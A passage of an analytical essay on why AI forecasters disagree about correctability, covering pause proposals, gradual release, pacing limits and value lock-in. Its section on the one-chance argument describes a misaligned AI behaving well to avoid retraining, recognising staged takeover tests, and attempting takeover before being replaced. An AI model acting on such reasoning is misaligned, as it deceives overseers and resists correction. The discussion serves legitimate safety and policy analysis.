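The forecasters disagree even about how fast AI is being adopted now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, whatever cautious hospitals do. Its example of a reckless company is the maker of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

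Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures in a 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree that most doctors use AI, but say it is often to transcribe dictated notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the public in their original essay. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

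Both sets of figures can be right, and the type of harm determines which set is relevant to correctability. If a chatbot slightly worsens each decision it helps with, the damage grows with hours of use, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are the relevant ones. Other harms can result from a single session. The AI Futures Project points to press reports that officials may have taken the formula for America's 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which the government denies. If they did, a few minutes of use affected world trade. For harms of this kind, the number of people with access matters more than the hours they spend.

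### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a workshop that members of both groups attended. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted a joint statement for the two groups to revise. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

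Its central idea is "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April.

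| Subject | What both groups accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Nobody has solved it, and tests often miss the failures | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, once people had rigorously shown a system to be safe |
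| Transparency | Developers should disclose their safety measures, outside auditors should check them, and whistleblowers need better protection | No stated difference |
| Wider use of AI | It is generally good, partly because people learn about the risks | How large the gap is between test scores and real usefulness |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether a lack of data from the real world would hold such progress back |

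For current systems, the two groups agree on much of what makes a mistake correctable. Tests miss misaligned behaviour, so nobody can count on noticing it. Both groups therefore want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also object to secrecy, because when only one company can see its progress, nobody else can notice a mistake or respond to it.

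This agreement fits the reversibility claim, but it isn't a clean test of it. The two groups also expect similar AI capabilities over the next few years, which alone could explain why they support the same policies. And none of the statement's eleven points sets a pace for development, where one would expect the groups to disagree.

Each group's view of the other's forecast is better evidence. The AI Futures Project accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor write that for anyone who expects superintelligence, restricting access to powerful AI is an appealing and possibly necessary policy. So each side can see how the other's forecast leads to its advice. The claim is right that beliefs about correctability connect the forecasts to the advice, but the two groups are unlikely to agree about correctability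 until they agree about what AI will be able to do.

The groups also disagree about what would settle their dispute. The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter that it is not a crux for them, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

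### A shared forecast and the mathematics of 2026

The two groups also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries on its own. The *AI 2027* group only barely accepted this.

In October 2026, more than two years before that date, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity, at least for now. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came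 the same month.

If mathematics counts as science, the shared forecast was too slow. The forecasters had also expected AI to be unable to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, yet by June 2026 METR had reported that agents could finish some tasks that take people weeks. Both misses are in the direction of the faster progress that *AI 2027* predicted.

These results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI learns. Mathematics resembles chess in the way that matters here, because a failed proof hurts nobody and a program such as Lean can check a finished one. An AI system can therefore make and correct enormous numbers of mistakes without waiting for real-world feedback, whereas a drug still has to go through trials in people. The results do weaken one of their other predictions, that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual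 tasks.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

The policy dispute is about who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can get it, such as licences to build models or a ban on open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download. They prefer resilience, in roughly Wildavsky's sense. In May 2026 they defended it in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but he thought its dangers were unusual enough to justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies can release.

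Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They think such measures would also fail. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They argue that if restrictions can delay the spread of advanced AI by only a few months, governments should put their effort into defence. They propose having experts look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do, paying people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

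The value of a few months' head start depends on how long defenders need. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need nine months to fix them, and attackers will have an equally good open model in six months. If the company releases its model to everyone today, attackers have nine months to exploit the flaws. If it gives the model only to defenders at first, attackers have three. If better preparation cuts the repair time to five months, attackers have five months after an open release and none after a restricted one. In this example, a short restriction and better defences each help, and they work best together. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to making this point when they write that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

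Kapoor and Narayanan have another objection, which can't be resolved with these numbers. To hold dangerous capabilities back for more than a few months, a government would need authority over open models, access to the companies' own models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that this expansion of government power would be permanent and extend to later technologies. Their argument is partly about whether the safeguard, rather than the AI, can be reversed, as in Pindyck's example of the scrubbers. But one of their own examples suggests that such powers are not always permanent. The US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s, and the courts and the executive later rolled the restrictions back.

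They also say in their original essay that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who accepts this could agree with Kokotajlo about every step of correction and still oppose a licence because too few of their fellow citizens shared the belief behind it. This disagreement would be about legitimate power, which is one of the alternatives to the claim that reversibility divides the two views.

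The AI Futures Project had already criticised the argument for resilience in its 2025 reply. It argues that defences such as spam filters and secure browsers work against ordinary criminals but would not stop a determined intelligence agency, and that a hostile superintelligence would be a much worse opponent. It also doubts that spreading a technology widely makes a government better able to respond to surprises. For example, a state that needed to tighten sanctions on a terrorist group quickly would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. The restrictions it has in mind would mostly bind large companies or be treaties between countries.

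Most of the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor list, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. But some, including the release of open models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this difficulty, and recommend pursuing those policies cautiously while staying ready to change course. A government that changes course can stop funding a programme, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Their advice on open models therefore depends on getting the forecast right.

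### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure what divides people like these. In a tournament it ran in 2022, AI experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

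Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The two groups read, debated and made forecasts together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

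| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

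Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Hugging Face break-in was alarming in a similar way, but an attack on another company's platform doesn't answer that question.

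Existential catastrophe in this study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This made the outcome irreversible by definition, yet the participants' probabilities still differed by a factor of more than 160. That looks like strong evidence for one alternative to the reversibility claim, namely that people disagree about how likely harm is.

It is weaker than it looks, because a probability of catastrophe already includes beliefs about correction. If *f* is the chance of a dangerous failure and *u* is the chance that people then fail to correct it in time, the chance of catastrophe is *f* × *u*. A concerned participant might reach 20 percent by putting *f* at 40 percent and *u* at 50 percent. A sceptic who agreed on *f* could reach 0.12 percent by putting *u* at 0.3 percent, and the two would then disagree only about correctability. But the sceptic could reach the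 same 0.12 percent by agreeing on *u* and putting *f* at 0.24 percent, and they would then disagree only about how likely a dangerous failure is.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement, with some in each part of this product. Participants differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans and how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, which both bear mostly on *f*. They also differed on whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and on how well society would respond to the danger, which is close to correctability. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the project, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. These three had become more hopeful that people would act, but nothing about AI itself had reassured them.

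The forecasts reflected broader habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted real demonstrations of danger before they would change their minds. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and to the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Waiting for a demonstration is sensible if people can still respond after the first serious one, so the sceptics' standard of evidence may itself depend on a belief that the harm could be corrected.

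The study had only 22 participants, half of them recruited through one movement, so it cannot represent everyone who argues about AI. It also predates nearly everything in the incident record, and its main questions were about what would happen, not how fast AI development should go. For at least one sceptic, even a large disagreement about likelihood did not imply a disagreement about policy, because a 1 percent chance that most of humanity would die and a 25 percent chance were both far too high and called for the same response.

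### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked about pace. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked them when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, with choices from "never" to "as fast as possible". They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

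The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster wanted AGI sooner, but they had few objections to safety research. Of all respondents, 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

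The statement about turning AI off was the closest either study came to a question about correctability. Thirty-five percent agreed with it. On a five-point scale, people who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4, and those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI gave it 1.8. The difference is large and in the direction the reversibility claim predicts.

But the statement covers only one of the four steps of correction. A person could be sure that an off switch will always work and still doubt that anyone will notice the harm in time or be willing to use the switch. OpenAI, for example, was able to switch off its flattering chatbot but had difficulty noticing the harm.

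The belief that AI would be easy to turn off also correlated with other beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own will expect it to be easy to turn off and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and either belief could explain a wish for speed. Field reports correlations between pairs of answers. To separate the two explanations, he would need to compare people who rate the danger equally but disagree about how easy AI would be to turn off.

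His sample limits the result further. About one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge that he had also attended. They gave the off switch statement an average of only 1.29, but every average he reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

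Field also ran an experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed. If one of the texts had changed people's minds about the off switch, Field could have asked them again how soon they wanted AGI and seen whether those answers changed too.

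A better experiment would describe an AI system with a fixed chance of a fault and a fixed amount of damage for each week the fault continues. Half of the participants would read that the maker can find the fault and withdraw the system within a week, and the other half would read that nobody can ever withdraw it. Everyone would say how long the maker should wait before releasing the system. If the reversibility claim is right, people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent should give similar answers when they read the same description.

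## Calls to halt or slow frontier AI

Anyone who asks for AI development to stop also has to say when it may start again. Someone who objects only to speed should be satisfied once enough time has passed, but a person who fears an irreversible step should want proof of safety first, however long that takes.

### Three conditions for resuming

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025, the institute issued its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, announcing it in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the widest ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want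 a treaty under which governments would monitor all large collections of AI chips and outlaw research that makes AI more powerful or cheaper to train.

| | Pause letter (2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Any work that could lead to superintelligence |
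| Minimum length | Six months | None | None |
| Condition for resuming | Shared safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | A far better understanding of AI than anyone has now |

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" objected partly to speed. It criticized an out-of-control race and quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced laboratories might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power for new models. It responded, "We agree. That point is now." The letter also called for well-justified confidence that a system's risks would be manageable, and for more confidence when the system's potential effects were larger. A laboratory could arguably have met that condition by showing that it would catch its mistakes in time.

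The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. No leading laboratory paused. The letter did not say who would decide when the new protocols were good enough, so the six months might well have ended in an argument about whether to extend the pause.

The 2025 statement has no time limit, which a signatory writing in Asia Times contrasted with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The prohibition could end as soon as both conditions were met, or last forever if they never were. Its supporters therefore object to building superintelligence before then, however slowly companies approach it. But one of the conditions, public support, has little to do with whether mistakes can be corrected. Someone who was sure that people could control superintelligence might still sign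 because they thought a few companies had no right to build it without asking the public. That dispute is about legitimate power, and it would continue even if everyone agreed on how correctable the mistakes were.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, so their ban would have to last until people understood AI much better. They don't list conditions for ending it, but they suggest finding ways to raise human intelligence so that smarter researchers could attempt the problem. Speed hardly matters to this argument because, by their reasoning, a company that reached superintelligence in 2060 with the understanding of 2025 would be as dangerous as one that reached it in 2027.

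### The one-chance argument

Their main reason is that trial and error cannot work for the system that matters most. The argument runs as follows:

1. If AI development continues, someone will build a system that is able to overpower humanity.
2. If that system turns against people, it will win, and nobody will be left to find the mistake and try again.
3. Safety methods therefore have to work on that system the first time.
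4. People can test those methods only on earlier systems, which differ from it in ways that matter.
5. Nobody understands AI well enough to know, without a real test, that the methods will carry over.
6. So nobody should build such a system until that understanding exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't climb aboard and repair it after launch. NASA landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars in 1976 but still lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The agency survived that failure and was able to build more probes.

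Earlier AI systems may differ from a dangerous one in their incentives as well as their ability. A weak system with bad aims has good reason to behave well, because people would otherwise catch it and retrain it. A system able to overpower humanity has no such reason. People could therefore learn almost nothing about the strong system from the weak one's good behaviour, even if both had the same aims and passed the same tests. Testers could stage a false opportunity to take over and watch what the strong system did, but a system that capable might recognise the trick.

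The argument is weaker in two places. Having to get a task right the first time does not mean that people will get it wrong, so someone who accepts the first four premises still needs a view about how likely the methods are to fail. The second premise also treats the power to win as something that a system either has or lacks. An early system might have only a 10 percent chance of success. If it expected its developers to replace it within months, it might try anyway, and if it failed, people would survive and know about the danger. They would get this warning only if the system acted before it became stronger, which is not safe to assume.

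### The case for gradual release

Supporters of gradual release also worry about untested leaps, but they propose smaller steps. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on Twitter that it is easy to create a continuous series of slightly better AI systems. A company could, for example, release successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single training run. Brockman saw an opportunity to make AI safer than OpenAI's earlier practice of rare, large upgrades had allowed. Each model would differ little from the last, so people could see problems while they were small and use them to prepare for the next model.

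In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, developers should treat existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to justify, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

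Brockman and Yudkowsky disagree about the fourth premise. Both could accept that a superintelligent system's victory would be final. But Brockman's argument holds only if the last harmless system is a good guide to the first dangerous one, and Yudkowsky denies that it is.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *f* be the chance that today's safety methods stop working somewhere between today's systems and one that could overpower people, and let *N* be the number of equal steps in between. If the methods are equally likely to fail at every step, and people can correct any failure before the last step, the chance of catastrophe is only *f*/*N*. If the methods fail precisely because a system has become able to win, the chance is *f* however small the steps are. If a share *c* of the risk is of this abrupt kind,

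chance of catastrophe = *c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *f*/*N*.

With *f* at 40 percent and 20 steps, the results are as follows.

| Share of the risk that is abrupt | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 21% |
| All | 40% |

Taking 200 steps instead of 20 would lower the middle figure only to 20.1 percent. Smaller steps therefore protect very well against one kind of failure but not at all against the other. Two people could agree on *f*, on the number of steps and on whether the last mistake would be final, and still disagree about whether to go ahead because they differ on *c*. Their dispute would be about what people can learn from using weaker systems, which is one of the alternatives to the reversibility claim.

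Gradual release also has an implicit speed limit. A company can take 20 small steps over ten years or one year, but it learns from each step only if it has time to study the results. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins of 2026. A company that completed a new model every month would have built about seven more by then without learning from the break-in. Someone who defends gradual release on safety grounds ought to want the time between models to exceed the time it takes to find a serious fault.

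### The argument from small failures

If people learn so much from small failures, preventing them might be a mistake. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne develop a version of this idea in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), which compares AI development to rock climbing. A climber without protection is likely to slip near the ground and suffer a few bruises, while good protection lets the climber get much higher before falling, and that fall may be fatal.

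They assume that AI will fail sooner or later, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. If all of this is true, safety measures do more harm than good on average.

Good safety measures might prevent failure altogether, as an optimist will argue, but they reduce expected harm only if they are very likely to succeed. Let *h* be the harm from an early failure, *H* the harm from a late one and *q* the chance that the measures prevent failure for good rather than only delay it. Expected harm falls only if (1 − *q*) × *H* is less than *h*, so *q* must be greater than 1 − *h*/*H*. If the late failure would be 100 times as bad, the measures have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. If it would be extinction, hardly any realistic value of *q* is high enough.

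A better reply is that development continues after an early failure. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its chatbot flatter people, then went on building stronger models. A climber who slips at two metres and starts again will still reach the dangerous height, so taking away the rope only adds minor injuries. Small failures make a large one less likely only if people learn from them or decide to stop because of them. Developers can learn many of the same lessons with less harm by attacking their own systems and recording near misses. Anthropic's classifier prevents harm and alerts a person to whatever it blocks, so people can still learn from what would have gone wrong.

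This reply answers only part of the argument. A filter that hides a fault from users without alerting developers removes a warning but leaves the cause in place. Anyone who believes that failure is inevitable and gets worse as AI grows more capable has a stronger reason to stop building more capable systems than to abandon safeguards, a conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome.

### Limits on the rate of progress

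By late 2026, some of the people building frontier AI rejected a halt but supported a speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He still thinks developers should now slow down enough to proceed safely, and he wants a law setting speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

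Only the last of Amodei's reasons concerns safety. Someone could accept the whole one-chance argument and still share his fear that an authoritarian state would ignore a ban.

Brockman has also moved towards supporting limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), he and Sam Altman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In a short commentary of the same title, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) quotes the article's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His complaint is fair if the company that wants to pass a threshold also judges its own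 safeguards, but less fair if someone else judges them.

A bill in the US Congress would give that job to the government. In November, three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, describes it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a floor for states to build on, with "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". A discussion draft followed in December.

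Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft contains the first direct limit on pace in a federal AI bill. It would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

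Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it at once, the speed limits could not have applied before the middle of 2028. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately. In the meantime, the government could stop a model it had identified as dangerous, but it could not use the speed limits to gain more time to identify one.

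### How to measure progress

Regulators who want to limit the growth of capabilities need a way to measure it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, together with other measurements. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to that token. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Both figures fall as prediction improves.

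Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross each one "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). This supports the reversibility claim unusually directly, because the limit would depend on how well people can notice what an AI system is doing, which is the first step in correcting it. Developers could go further as their monitoring improved.

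Jared Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

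That omission is large. Ben Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The comparison also poses a problem for gradual release, because two models can be nearly identical on one measure and far apart on another.

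Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's other concerns. A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time discovering better ways to train. A limit on computing power, the kind the 2023 letter favoured, would also leave companies free to look for better ways to train.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would spot this trick immediately, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and their colleague Alek Westover suspect that existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman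 AI researchers through further training alone. They still support Pachocki's limit as a start, provided a reasonable third party enforces it.

A rule about computing time would avoid some of these problems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything its chips do and move chips from capabilities research to other work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of computing time, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. They think strong auditing could keep the error in such figures to about 6 percent even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. The scheme would slow development without slowing adoption, which should appeal to anyone who wants people to benefit from AI in the meantime.

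### What a speed limit buys

Nearly all these schemes create an overhang, which is progress that companies hold back and can release quickly when a limit ends. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

The answer depends on the kind of mistake people fear. Suppose AI's ability rises by one level a month and reaches level 4 in month 4. A limit might halve the speed of progress from then on. Alternatively, everyone might stop for 12 months. Progress could then resume at its old speed, or at three times that speed as companies use what they discovered during the pause.

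| Policy | Month when AI reaches level 10 | Time gained | Levels gained during a four-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | None | 4 |
| Half speed | 16 | 6 months | 2 |
| Stop, then old speed | 22 | 12 months | 0 during the stop, 4 afterwards |
| Stop, then triple speed | 18 | 8 months | 0 during the stop, 12 afterwards |

The first kind of fault is one that people can correct, but only slowly. They need four months to find and repair it, and they succeed if AI advances by no more than three levels in that time. They fail if there is no limit on the rate of progress, but always succeed at half speed. A pause helps with any fault they repair before it ends. After that, they are no better off than before the pause, and much worse off if it leaves an overhang. For faults of this kind, a lasting limit on the rate is better than a pause.

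Suppose instead that a system at level 10 could overpower humanity and that one failure there would be final. Slowing or stopping would then help only by giving people more time to prepare for the first attempt, so the 12-month stop is the best of the four policies, and even the stop with an overhang is better than half speed.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. If the safety methods have a 20 percent chance of failing at level 10, and each year of preparation removes a quarter of the remaining risk, 12 months would lower the chance to 15 percent and six months to about 17 percent. Getting it below 1 percent would take more than 10 years. Someone who started at 95 percent, which is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, would need almost 16 years. They therefore ask for a ban that lasts until understanding is good enough, and a speed limit alone would not satisfy them.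 Delay also has drawbacks that these figures don't include, such as the ways a pause can fail that Nick Bostrom describes in his case for early superintelligence.

The figures also depend on the assumption that people learn as time passes. If people learn about the next system mainly by studying the current one, as OpenAI's argument for gradual release implies, they will learn more slowly when models arrive more slowly. In the extreme case, they would reach level 10 later but no better prepared.

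## Lock-in of power and values

A halt or speed limit works only if somebody has the power to enforce it, and that power may be as hard to take back as a dangerous AI system. Advocates of caution and dynamists both fear permanent lock-in, but they disagree about what is likely to cause it.

### How a regime could last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe one mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and they don't need superintelligence. A regime with such AI could keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if it could

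1. preserve its goals exactly;
2. enforce them without human help;
3. prevent any rival from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

Writing preserves goals poorly because nobody can ask the people who wrote a text, such as the Bible, about a dilemma created by a new technology. A regime could instead store an AI mind that knew its founders' views in detail, and consult it whenever a new question arose. Copying errors would hardly matter if the regime kept several copies. If each copy of a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies on different continents would stop one disaster from destroying most of them.

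Past regimes were vulnerable because they relied on people to enforce their rule, and people die, change their minds or refuse orders. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, so disloyalty and defeat probably matter more than old age. Loyal AI soldiers would not stage a coup or stand aside during one.

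An AI system's values might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could keep resetting its systems to a tested state. For hard decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each differently and have them debate the answer. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the regime could ban the argument, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

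Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because rival powers defeated Germany. A world regime with no military equal would only have to stop its own subjects from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues calculated in 2022 that about $10 an hour would rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, an AI guard watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the average person's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After another decade like that, the same guard would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year.

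All of this requires AI that reliably does what the regime wants, and nobody yet knows how to build it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier problem than today's developers do, because it would need AI of only roughly human ability and, without competitors, could use slow, expensive safety methods. If people keep building more powerful AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up in charge.

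Solving alignment would stop an AI from locking in its own power and values, but it would also give whoever controls the AI a way to lock in theirs. People who expect alignment to fail will therefore worry mostly about the AI, while those who expect it to succeed have more reason to worry about who gives the AI its orders. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the more important question is how much power superintelligence confers, whether on its user or on itself. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

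### Doubts about permanence

Even some people who take lock-in seriously have had doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be humanity's most important century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. He called his account of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail.

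The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in. But that possibility matters little for policy, because a regime that lasts a million years is irreversible for everyone who lives under it.

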